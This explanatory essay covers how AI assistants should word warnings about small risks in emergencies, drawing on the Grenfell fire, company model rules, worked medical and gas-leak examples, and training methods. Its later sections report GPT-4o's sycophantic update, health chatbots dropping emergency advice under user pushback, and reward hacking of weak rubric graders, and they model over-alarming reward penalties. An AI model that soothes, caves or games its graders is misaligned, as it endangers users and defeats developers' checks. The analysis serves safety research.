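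All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up sessions, most people still followed a robot that an experimenter had told them was broken. When the robot pointed six people toward a dark room partly blocked by furniture, two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until someone fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

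The result is alarming but limited. The group that saw the robot fail had about 13 people, so the true share who would refuse to follow it could be as high as one in five. The volunteers also knew they were in a study, and they may have assumed that a robot labeled as an emergency guide knew the building better than they did. In Robinette's earlier experiments with computer-simulated buildings, people tended to abandon a robot after it made a mistake. Real smoke may make people more dependent on guidance, or people may just choose differently at a screen.

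Later work suggests that people defer to a machine even when it isn't physically present. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the smoke experiment, asked people to decide in a simulation whether briefly glimpsed figures were enemies or civilians. A robot then disagreed at random. People reversed their judgment in most of those cases, and it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. The visual task was difficult but put no one in danger, and there appears to be no similar experiment with a chatbot in a staged emergency.

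If people follow a robot they know is broken, a warning that AI can make mistakes will probably not protect them. An AI adviser should therefore give instructions that are safe to follow even when it is wrong.

### When the risk at Grenfell Tower stopped being small

Shortly before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story apartment block in London. The fire eventually killed 72 people. Residents who called the emergency number were told to stay in their apartments, because British firefighters had long advised people in tower blocks to "stay put" unless fire or smoke reached them.

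This was normally good advice. Concrete walls and fire doors should hold a fire inside one apartment, and people who crowd onto a smoky staircase can be hurt or get in the firefighters' way. According to guidance from the Local Government Association, fire crews had to help more than five people get out in only 22 of more than 8,000 fires in such blocks in 2009–10, or less than 0.3%.

At Grenfell, flames spread through the building's combustible cladding and reached the top by about 1:27 a.m. Control room operators told callers to stay where they were and assured them that firefighters were coming. In 2019, the public inquiry found that these assurances were not well founded, because the operators knew too little about conditions in the tower or whether crews could reach people. They did not always ask callers about the conditions around them, and nobody had trained them properly in when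 to tell a caller to leave.

The inquiry concluded that commanders could and should have decided between 1:30 and 1:50 to evacuate the tower, and that fewer people would probably have died if they had. The control room changed its advice at about 2:35, and the commander at the scene formally dropped "stay put" at 2:47. Even then, some operators failed to make clear that callers had to leave. Smoke on the stairs had become a danger to life by about 2:20, so the delay had made both staying and leaving more dangerous.

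The operators did not have the benefit of hindsight. They were miles away, were handling far more calls than they had prepared for, and were following a policy that had worked in thousands of fires. But those fires had stopped being a good guide to this one. Suppose, for illustration, that flames climb several floors up the outside in 90% of fires that need a large evacuation and in 1 in 1,000 of the others. Of 100,000 fires, 275 would need a large evacuation. About 248 of those would show such flames, as would about 100 of the other 99,725. Seeing the flames would therefore have raised the chance that the building needed evacuating from under 0.3% to 248 in 348, or 71%.

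### Saying what would change the advice

An adviser who tells people to stay where they are is relying on the risk being below the threshold for leaving. The adviser can work out in advance what kind of sign would push it above. In terms of odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't), leaving becomes the better choice when

odds of danger before the sign × strength of the sign > C / B

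The strength of a sign is how many times more common it is when the danger is real than when it isn't. C and B are the harm and benefit of leaving, as in the threshold formula. If B is 20 times C, the right-hand side is 0.05. The odds for an ordinary tower fire are about 0.0028, so a sign has to be about 18 times more common in fires that spread than in fires that don't to justify leaving. Flames climbing the outside are 900 times more common in fires that spread, using the invented figures above.

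Nobody needs to do this calculation during a fire, because experts can choose the signs beforehand and the adviser can include them in the first instruction: "Stay inside with your door shut. If smoke gets in, or you see fire on the outside of the building, leave by the stairs if you can get through. Don't wait for permission." The caller can then correct the adviser's mistake without having to recognize it as a mistake.

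Assistants need such conditions even more than dispatchers do, because a text assistant usually can't contact the user again, and its answer stays on the screen after the facts have changed. A control room can call people back, although at Grenfell even people who were still on the line got the new advice too late. If the danger is moving, as in a wildfire, the assistant should also say when and where to check again.

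A warning sign is useful only if the person can notice it in time to act. "If the fire spreads" is a poor sign for someone in a closed apartment, who may not notice the fire spreading in time. A parent can more easily act on "If your child becomes hard to wake or keeps vomiting, go to the emergency room." An assistant should also avoid suggesting that all is well until the sign appears, and can add, "If you aren't sure, go."

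Naming a sign to watch for does not justify delaying an action that is already needed, as emergency care was for the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test. When the risk is above the threshold from the start, the assistant may be more useful if it names a change that should not alter the advice. Pain from a heart attack can come and go, and the husband with the tight chest may want to cancel the ambulance once he feels better. The assistant can tell his wife beforehand, "Even if the pain stops, let the crew check him."

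## What a rule for emergency answers should say

Because nobody at an AI company checks a reply before a frightened person reads it, the company has to decide in advance how its model should describe a small chance of disaster, and train the model to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how they want their models to behave. These documents rule out some bad emergency answers but don't specify how large a risk must be before a model should tell someone to act.

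### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) holds Anthropic's model to a stricter standard of honesty than most people apply to one another. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, and should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people, and a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. By this standard, Claude can't tell a bystander that chest compressions won't injure a man whose heart has stopped, because more often than not they do.

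Askell and colleagues also forbid misleading people with true statements, for example through selective emphasis. A model that mentioned only heartburn to keep the couple calm would break this rule. But the rule covers only attempts to mislead, and a model might not mention a heart attack because it thought one too unlikely. That model would fail only in its duty to volunteer useful information, which they call a weak duty and which can give way when a fact isn't helpful enough to include. A model can therefore be honest by this standard and still omit the one fact that would have made the couple call an ambulance.

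The constitution is firmer about danger to life. Operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can limit what it discusses. But whatever their instructions, Claude should by default refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to human life. For example, it should do this if someone using a recipe app mentions a smell of gas, even if the operator has limited it to cooking.

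But "a risk to human life" has no lower limit, and almost any headache or fall carries some risk of death. A model that took the phrase literally would send nearly everyone who mentioned one to hospital. Askell and colleagues clearly don't want that, since they warn Claude against needless caveats and excessive caution. They also forbid creating false urgency, so Claude may not tell the husband that he is probably having a heart attack just to get him moving. Claude has to judge how strongly to warn someone about a 2% risk.

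Askell and colleagues suggest in the constitution that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its reply will work as a policy for all of them. Their example is a question about dangerous household chemicals, where the worry is that someone might misuse the answer, but the exercise could also help in emergencies. If 1,000 people wrote that their husbands' chests had felt tight since dinner, and 2% of the men were having heart attacks, the same reply would go to 20 people whose husbands were in serious danger and 980 whose husbands were not. Claude would have to find the wording that did best for all 1,000.

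### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and a soothing answer can lead a sick man to go to bed instead of getting help.

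In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A small risk of a heart attack is a difficult case, because a soothing answer and an alarming one can both be true.

The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) had more specific rules on these points. It prohibited lying, including deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. If someone seemed to be in imminent danger, the model was to give general safety advice and point them to local emergency services. It was also to express uncertainty, especially when a mistake could do serious harm. That last rule is sensible for most questions, but in an emergency the model should express uncertainty about the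 danger and not about the instruction it gives.

OpenAI also ranks its rules, separating hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as not helping someone make a bomb. Truthfulness is a default, though only an explicit instruction can override it.

Two later changes bear on emergencies. In August, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). For most assistants, the most important limit in an emergency is that they can't call for help themselves. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the October edition, OpenAI tells models to help users reflect, but not to treat a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made. So an assistant may urge the husband to accept an ambulance,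 but it may not act as though he has agreed.

Google's nearest equivalent is a much shorter set of policy guidelines for its Gemini app. They list outputs that Gemini should avoid, including false disaster alerts and medical claims that contradict the scientific consensus. The list helps prevent false statements but gives little guidance on how to word a true warning about an unlikely danger.

Anthropic and OpenAI also allow some lies that the user requests. In OpenAI's system, an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. Askell and colleagues don't consider Claude dishonest if a user asks it to lie to them and it does. That makes sense for games and fiction, but in an emergency a terrified woman might write, "Please just tell me he'll be fine," and she may well believe the answer. The companies' rules on preventing harm would probably stop a model from lying to her, but it would be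 safer to say explicitly that in an emergency an assistant should treat such a message as a request for comfort, not as permission to lie.

### A procedure in seven steps

Neither company specifies how likely a danger has to be before an answer mentions it, what should come first in the answer, or when to give a number. The procedure proposed below addresses those gaps. It draws on the research on dispatchers, warnings and risk wording, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

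| Step | What the assistant does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether delay does harm | Treats the case as an emergency if the risk is above the threshold for acting, or if it can't tell and the possible harm is death or lasting injury. | The threshold is arithmetic, but the weights are a judgment. |
| 2. Give the first action | Puts a direct instruction in the first sentence. | Callers agreed to CPR more often after firm wording, though not in a randomized trial. Where to put it in a written answer is a judgment. |
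| 3. Get human help on the way | Tells the person whom to contact, and never implies that it has made the call. | Official first-aid advice. |
| 4. Name the greater danger truthfully | Gives the reason in a sentence, and admits it if the danger is unlikely. | Some evidence that reasons persuade people. Honesty is also an ethical judgment. |
| 5. Give a number only if the person asks or it would change their choice | Uses people out of 100 or 1,000, with the same denominator for every risk. | Good evidence on the format, but from calm readers. Waiting to be asked is a judgment. |
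| 6. Say what would change the advice | Names a sign that the person can notice in time, or one that should not change the advice. | A judgment, supported by what went wrong at Grenfell Tower. |
| 7. Answer a direct question about risk directly | Starts with "yes", "no", a figure or "I don't know". | Evidence that stating uncertainty precisely costs little trust. The rest is a judgment. |

The first action is often to call for help, as with chest pain. If something else must come before the call, the assistant should first get the person out of immediate danger. For example, someone who smells gas should leave the house before phoning.

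The assistant should usually wait to be asked for a number. This is the most debatable part of the rule, because most people seem to prefer numbers. But a first answer has to be very short, and people could take a bare "2 in 100" as permission to stay home. The assistant should offer a number unprompted if it might change a reasonable person's choice.

Family doctors in Britain use something like the sixth step every day. They call it safety-netting, a term the doctor Roger Neighbour introduced in the 1980s. For example, a doctor who sends a feverish child home tells the parents what to watch for and when to come back. There is little evidence on which wording gets parents to return in time.

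OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates its principles with pairs of good and bad replies, often to hard prompts near a decision boundary. The four invented cases below illustrate this procedure in the same way.

### A husband who refuses an ambulance

The woman tells her husband she is going to call an ambulance, and he objects. She tells the assistant that he still thinks it's heartburn and will be furious if she calls, and she asks what the odds really are that it's his heart.

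A poor answer would be: "It's impossible to say without an examination, but most chest pain isn't caused by the heart. You know him best, so trust your instincts." This dodges her question, offers a statistic that sounds like a reason to wait, and hands the decision back to someone who wrote because she couldn't make it alone. A better answer would be:

> Call now. I don't have a reliable figure for someone at home, but the advice is the same whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 30 in 100. It's probably heartburn, but only a heart tracing and blood tests can rule out a heart attack. Let the crew come even if the pain stops. He can still refuse to go to hospital after they've checked him.

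She asked for the odds, so the assistant admits it has no good figure and explains why she doesn't need one. It also gives her something to say to her husband. Agreeing to let a crew check him is a smaller decision than agreeing to go to hospital, and he can still refuse.

This matches official advice. England's National Health Service tells people to call 999 for sudden chest pain that makes the chest feel tight or heavy, and the American Heart Association tells them to call 911 for chest discomfort that lasts more than a few minutes. American first-aid guidelines from 2024 also support chewing an aspirin while waiting for help, unless the person is allergic or a doctor has told them to avoid it. The answer leaves out aspirin because the dispatcher can ask about allergies, ulcers and blood thinners. If the dispatcher doesn't mention aspirin, the assistant can raise it in a later message.

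### A son afraid of breaking his father's ribs

A man writes that his 81-year-old father has collapsed, won't wake up and is making strange gasping noises. The son took a first-aid class years ago and is afraid he'll break something if he presses on his father's chest.

A poor answer would be: "CPR is safe, so you won't hurt him. Check whether he's breathing normally, and consider calling emergency services if he doesn't improve." The first sentence is probably false. The second asks for information that the son has already given, since gasping isn't normal breathing, and then suggests that the call can wait. A better answer would be:

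> Call 911, put the phone on speaker and get him flat on the floor. Push hard and fast in the center of his chest, about two pushes a second. Gasping isn't normal breathing, and his heart has probably stopped. You may break a rib, but waiting is far more dangerous. Don't stop to read messages. Keep going until the crew takes over or he starts breathing normally.

The American Heart Association likewise tells bystanders to call 911 and push hard and fast in the center of the chest. Its guidelines recommend 100 to 120 compressions a minute, each at least two inches (5 cm) deep for an adult. The answer omits the depth because a dispatcher on speakerphone can coach the bystander during compressions.

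The son didn't ask how likely a fracture was, so the answer doesn't give a figure. If he asks, the assistant should tell him that about 55 in 100 people who get CPR for a stopped heart have a fracture from it.

### A child who has swallowed silica gel

A mother writes that her two-year-old bit open a small packet from a shoebox and swallowed some of the beads. The packet is labeled "Silica gel. Do not eat." The child seems fine, and the mother asks whether to go to the emergency room.

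Here the likely mistake is false alarm: "Swallowing any non-food item can be life-threatening for a toddler. Go to the nearest emergency room immediately." That would cost the family a frightening night and the hospital some of its time, and next time the mother might not bother to ask. A better answer would be:

> If she's choking or struggling to breathe, call 911. If not, she probably doesn't need the emergency room. Take any beads out of her mouth and give her a few sips of water. Silica gel isn't poisonous, and the main danger is choking. Call Poison Control at 1-800-222-1222 to make sure. Go to the emergency room if she keeps coughing, drooling or vomiting.

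American poison centers give much the same advice. The label matters because similar packets can contain iron powder or quicklime, and quicklime can burn the mouth. If the mother hadn't mentioned the label, the assistant should have asked her to read it to the poison specialist.

A small change in her message would make this calm answer dangerous. Suppose she wrote that her daughter had swallowed something round and shiny, "probably a coin". A coin usually passes harmlessly, but a button battery looks like a coin and can badly burn a child's throat within two hours. If nobody saw the object clearly, the assistant should tell the mother to take her daughter to an emergency room for an X-ray now, even though a coin is more likely.

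Official advice differs on what to do on the way. The National Capital Poison Center in Washington recommends giving honey to children over a year old who have swallowed a battery in the past 12 hours, provided this doesn't delay the trip. The Child Accident Prevention Trust, a British charity, tells parents not to let the child eat or drink. An assistant that doesn't know which country the family is in should leave the decision about honey to the poison line and tell the family to set off.

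### A smell of gas at night

At two in the morning, a father types that his kitchen smells faintly of rotten eggs. His children are asleep, and he asks whether it's worth waking them.

A poor answer would be: "A faint smell often comes from a burner that isn't fully off. Check the stove, open a window, and call your gas company in the morning if it continues." All of this sounds practical, but it sends him toward the leak, probably in the dark, where he is likely to turn on a light. A spark from the switch could ignite the gas. A better answer would be:

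> Yes, wake them and take everyone outside now. Don't touch any light switches, even though it's dark, and don't light anything. Call 911 or the gas company once you're well away from the house. It may be a small leak, but gas can explode. Stay out until they tell you it's safe, even if the smell fades.

The last sentence covers a fading smell, which should not change the advice. People's noses get used to gas, so the smell can seem to fade while the leak gets worse.

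This answer also has to end the conversation, because even a sensible follow-up question would keep the father indoors using his phone. Many American gas companies tell people to leave at once and not to use a phone until they are outside. British advice is the same on flames and switches, but adds opening doors and windows and turning off the gas at the meter if possible. Apart from the phone number, the answer above works in both countries because it leaves out the steps on which their advice differs.

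### When a case doesn't fit the script

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and do harm when people follow them rigidly. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule could change how it sees itself. For example, they suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule such as "Always tell them to call an ambulance" could have the same effect, and the harm might then spread to conversations unrelated to emergencies.

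But Askell and colleagues also accept that clear rules make most sense when errors would cause serious harm or when judgment may not be reliable enough. Emergencies meet both conditions. ChatGPT Health, for example, identified a warning sign in the asthma patient and still advised waiting. OpenAI also says that a model rarely knows the user's whole situation, and that specific guidance makes its answers to similar prompts more consistent. Two people with the same symptoms should not get opposite advice because they worded their questions differently.

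A script can still be wrong for the person using it. Suppose the son in the earlier example adds that his father has signed an order refusing resuscitation. Comparing a broken rib with death no longer settles whether the son should do chest compressions, because his father may have decided that he didn't want to be revived. The assistant should tell the son to call 911 and mention the order immediately, instead of repeating the instruction to push on his father's chest.

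Someone hiding from an intruder could reveal where they are by speaking to a dispatcher. In much of the United States, they can text 911 instead. In Britain, if they can't speak, they can dial 999 from a mobile phone and press 55 when prompted to let the operator know the call is genuine.

The procedure can handle such cases if it fixes the order of the steps and leaves the choice of action open. It should also give the reason for each step, so that a model can recognize when the reason doesn't apply. The model should have more freedom to change the action than to drop the urgency, because wrongly sending someone out of the house by the back door usually does less harm than wrongly telling them to stay.

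### Where no ambulance comes

Telling someone to call an ambulance helps only if there is one to call. Nee-Kofi Mould-Millman and colleagues surveyed emergency medical services in Africa and reported in 2017 that organized ambulance systems covered fewer than one in ten people on the continent. Elsewhere, a rural ambulance may take more than an hour to arrive, and some families worry more about the bill than about the symptoms.

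This is why the third step is to get human help by whatever means is fastest. First-aid organizations usually advise against driving someone with chest pain to hospital, because an ambulance brings a defibrillator and trained people. That advice makes sense if the ambulance takes 10 minutes. If it takes 90 and a neighbor can drive the person to hospital in 30, waiting means an extra hour without any care, in a home that has no defibrillator either.

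Asking where the user is would take time, but an assistant can give an instruction that works whether or not an ambulance is available quickly: "Call an ambulance. If one can't come soon, have someone drive him to the nearest hospital now." People who can get an ambulance quickly lose a few seconds reading the second sentence, but it could save a life where ambulances are slow.

CPR is harder to adapt. Telling a man in a remote village to continue CPR on his father until the crew arrives doesn't tell him when to stop if no crew comes. Guidelines for wilderness rescue generally allow people to stop after about 30 minutes without any sign of life, except in special cases such as severe hypothermia. An assistant should tell him this when he asks, or when it becomes clear that nobody is coming. It should also tell him that CPR alone seldom restarts a heart, since he may otherwise believe that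 his father died because he got tired.

### How much people want to know

Some people feel calmer when they know every detail, while others would rather not hear the odds. In 1983 the psychologists Suzanne Miller and Charles Mangan tested this by giving 40 women either a lot of information or very little before an examination of the cervix. The women tended to be less tense when the amount matched how they usually coped with stress.

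Askell and colleagues recognize that people differ in how much they want to know. Someone with a serious diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and Claude may need to find out gently what they want to know. There is no time for that in an emergency, so the procedure is to give everyone one short reason and give more detail only to people who ask. This is imperfect because some people who would want a number won't think to ask for it.

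An answer should also include the reason for acting, even if the person would rather not know it. The husband might prefer never to hear the words "heart attack", but without them he has no reason to accept an ambulance. The answer can leave out his chances of survival if he doesn't want to hear them, because they wouldn't change what he should do tonight.

If he picks up the phone himself and asks whether he is going to die, the assistant can reassure him truthfully. In rich countries, more than nine in ten people who reach hospital with a heart attack survive at least the first month. The assistant can say, "Probably not, even if this is a heart attack, as long as you get to hospital quickly. Call now."

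## Training AI models to avoid both false calm and false alarm

A company that has written a rule for emergency answers still has to train its model to follow it. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can learn to tell a man with a tight chest to go to bed if the reward is based on what people like, or to send people with colds to hospital if the reward punishes missed emergencies too heavily.

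### How approval can teach a model to soothe

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training made it worse in GPT-4o. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made the model flatter ChatGPT users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because people in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

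Users' ratings are a poor safeguard because people like sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, who rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and trusted the model more. The conversations were about personal conflicts, not symptoms. But a user with symptoms who is told he can go to bed may well click thumbs-up, and that rating will stay positive even if he dies.

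Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify such a preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the main model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behavior. In the simplest case, all soothing answers earn one reward and all other answers earn a lower one. Then

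new odds of soothing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose the model soothes people 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and the reward gap is 1. With β = 1, it will soothe them 40% of the time, and with β = 2, 65% of the time, although the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore also teach a model to correct people, if the reward model scores corrections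 higher.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a user's false belief. They calculate how large the penalty must be to stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test it. In an emergency, the developer would also have to decide which belief is false. For example, a husband who says he has heartburn is probably right, but he is wrong to conclude that he can safely go to bed. The penalty should therefore apply to answers that accept that conclusion.

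Training a model to sound caring can also make it less reliable and more sycophantic. This happened in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), even though the instructions for writing warmer answers, which asked for "sincere reassurance", also said to keep every fact unchanged. Researchers disagree about how model size affects sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy tends to rise with size, while *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which greater size and training for reasoning both strengthened resistance to it.

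The most direct evidence on emergencies comes from *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), which tested three WhatsApp health chatbots that serve people in India, South Africa and Kenya. An AI model simulated users who described a dangerous symptom and then downplayed it. The chatbots recognized emergencies at first but withdrew their advice when the user pushed back without giving new medical facts. One told a woman who was 32 weeks pregnant, and whose baby was moving less, that a couple of small movements "can be normal". Another told a parent that a child with signs of meningitis might be getting better. All three chatbots had this weakness. They ran on versions of ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a model Google trained for medicine.

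People may also apply emotional pressure. In a test case from *MedPRESS* (2026), a user whose possible stroke symptoms have faded says the same thing turned out fine before and accuses the model of ignoring that experience. A model that has learned to please people may then stop urging emergency care, although stroke symptoms need it even when they improve.

### A reward with four penalties

A developer could instead score answers by the harm they risk. Suppose an answer loses 200 points for a missed emergency, 1 point for a needless alarm, 5 points for a false statement, and 0.01 points for each word over 60. All four weights are invented, and the first two come from the chest pain example. The table shows the average points that five answers would lose if the husband's risk is 2%.

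| Answer | Missed emergency | Needless alarm | False statement | Excess length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call an ambulance now. It's probably heartburn, but it could be a heart attack." | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| The same advice in 160 words | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| "Heartburn often feels like this. Try an antacid." | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| "He's having a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." | 0 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 0 | 5.88 |
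| "It can't be his heart. Let him sleep." | 4.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 9.00 |

"He's having a heart attack" is false 98% of the time, and "It can't be his heart" is always false because his symptoms don't rule out a heart attack. The short, honest warning loses the fewest points. Without the penalty for false statements, the exaggerated warning would score just as well, and even a tiny bonus for getting people to act would make it score higher. Without the length penalty, training would not favor the short version. But if that penalty started at 10 words instead of 60, the model might drop the reason for calling.

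The balance between the first two penalties determines how often the model raises the alarm. Suppose it answers 10,000 messages, and every answer is short and true, so only these two penalties matter. Of the messages, 1,000 are about people with symptoms like the husband's, who have a 2% risk, so 20 of them are having an emergency. The other 9,000 are about people with milder symptoms and a 0.1% risk, which adds nine emergencies.

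| Policy | Emergencies missed | Needless alarms | Points lost at 200 per miss | Points lost at 2,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure everyone | 29 | 0 | 5,800 | 58,000 |
| Alarm only the 2% group | 9 | 980 | **2,780** | 18,980 |
| Alarm everyone | 0 | 9,971 | 9,971 | **9,971** |

With a penalty of 200 for a missed emergency, the model scores best by alarming only the people with worrying symptoms, but with a penalty of 2,000 it scores best by alarming everyone. The higher penalty lowers the risk at which an alarm is worthwhile from 1/201, or about 0.5%, to 1/2,001, or about 0.05%, which is below the risk in the milder group. The best policy changes at a penalty of 999, because alarming everyone catches nine more emergencies but causes 8,991 more needless alarms, or 999 for each extra emergency caught. A developer who raised the penalty after a widely reported death might not notice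 that the model had begun alarming everyone if the company's tests contained only emergencies.

The mix of training cases can have the same effect. If the developer added emergencies until they made up 1% of the milder messages, and the model couldn't tell them apart from the rest, it would score best by alarming everyone, even with a penalty of 200. Medical test sets often contain far more emergencies than real life does, so developers who train on similar sets need to correct for this.

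There appears to be no published experiment in which developers trained a model with too large a penalty for missed emergencies and measured the false alarms. *CRS-Triage* (2026), a system for sorting emergency patients, already penalizes under-triage more than over-triage and multiplies each penalty by the number of urgency levels the model was off. A chatbot trained this way would be penalized less for recommending a needless appointment than for recommending a needless ambulance.

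### Training on a written rule

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for training on explicit rules instead of human ratings. An early version was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, in which a model criticized and revised its own answers using a list of principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, also teaches a model to reason about the rules before it answers. It has four main steps:

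1. Developers give a model a user's message together with the relevant part of a written policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers delete the policy from the message and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
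4. In reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy scores new answers.

Guan and colleagues trained OpenAI's o-series reasoning models this way, mostly on requests for dangerous or sensitive content, without any human-written reasoning or answers. The models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. It is encouraging that both kinds of error fell at once, but nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on emergency advice.

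A developer could use the seven-step procedure as the policy and train a model on pairs of similar cases that need different answers, such as a toddler who has swallowed silica gel and one who may have swallowed a button battery. Reasoning about a threshold might have helped ChatGPT Health with the asthma patient. But reasoning takes time, so an assistant should give the first instruction before reasoning about the rest.

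### Using rubric scores as the reward

A rubric breaks a good answer down into criteria, each worth points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (points for good features present + points for bad features avoided) / total points

Suppose a rubric for the chest pain question gives 10 points for mentioning emergency services and 5 each for giving a reason, listing warning signs and saying that the assistant can't make a diagnosis. The 110-word hedged answer that put its advice at the end would score 25 out of 25. The 38-word answer that began "Call an ambulance now" would score only 15, so training on this rubric would teach the model to write the worse answer.

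Mahmoud and colleagues found that training a model with a weak grader can increasingly reward answers that don't meet the grading criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics. Another AI model graded the answers, and a panel of three stronger models checked the grades. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or just touched on the topic. Such a grader might accept "you may want to consider calling emergency services" as an instruction to call.

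A stronger grader made fewer mistakes, and the model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, kept improving throughout training. But better grading didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out.

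All the judges were AI models, and the model they judged was small and old, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current systems. Even so, an emergency rubric should deduct points for exaggeration, delay and clutter. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training only on HealthBench criteria that doctors strongly agreed on, including emergency referral and responding well to uncertainty. That should make the scores more reliable, but a rubric that rewards referral should also penalize needless referral.

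Rubric training can greatly raise benchmark scores. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the grades it gave its own answers to an easier part of HealthBench. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3 on the hard part. Given Mahmoud and colleagues' results, it would be useful to know how much longer its answers had become.

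### Training for calibrated language

Neither a written rule nor a rubric guarantees that a model's "probably" conveys the right probability. Band, Li and colleagues developed an influential method for training models directly for calibration in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They call a model calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated predictions. For example, when readers are 70% sure of something, it should be true about 70% of the time.

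Band and colleagues used trivia questions to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Llama first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarized them in one paragraph, stating each claim with confidence that matched how often it appeared. They trained Llama on these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning, in which another model read Llama's paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

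This made readers' predictions much better calibrated than those based on a model trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. Both human and simulated readers showed the improvement. In tests with simulated readers, it carried over to biomedical questions and biographies.

The logarithm makes this reward well suited to small risks. If the real risk is 2%, an answer that leads readers to believe it is 0.1% scores about 0.041 points lower on average than an accurate one. If the real risk is 50%, an answer that leads them to believe it is 48% loses only 0.0008 points, about a fiftieth as much, though both errors are about two percentage points. If an answer convinces readers that a heart attack is impossible and one happens, the penalty is infinite.

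In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to choose words that match their own uncertainty. They asked the models 5,654 trivia questions, ten times each, and measured how consistent the answers were. They then added a word such as "likely" or "possible" to each answer to reflect that consistency, and trained the models on the edited answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that wording and consistency are unrelated, the models' scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy, which they checked for one model, fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times would still learn to call it "certain".

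The method's word scale would be dangerous for small risks because it uses "impossible" for anything up to 10%. It would turn the husband's 2% risk into "It is impossible that he's having a heart attack," though the same wording may do little harm in trivia. Ten samples are also too few, because a possibility that appears in 2% of the model's answers would be missing from all ten about 82% of the time. Adapting the method for emergencies would require many more samples and a scale that separates 2% from 0.1%.

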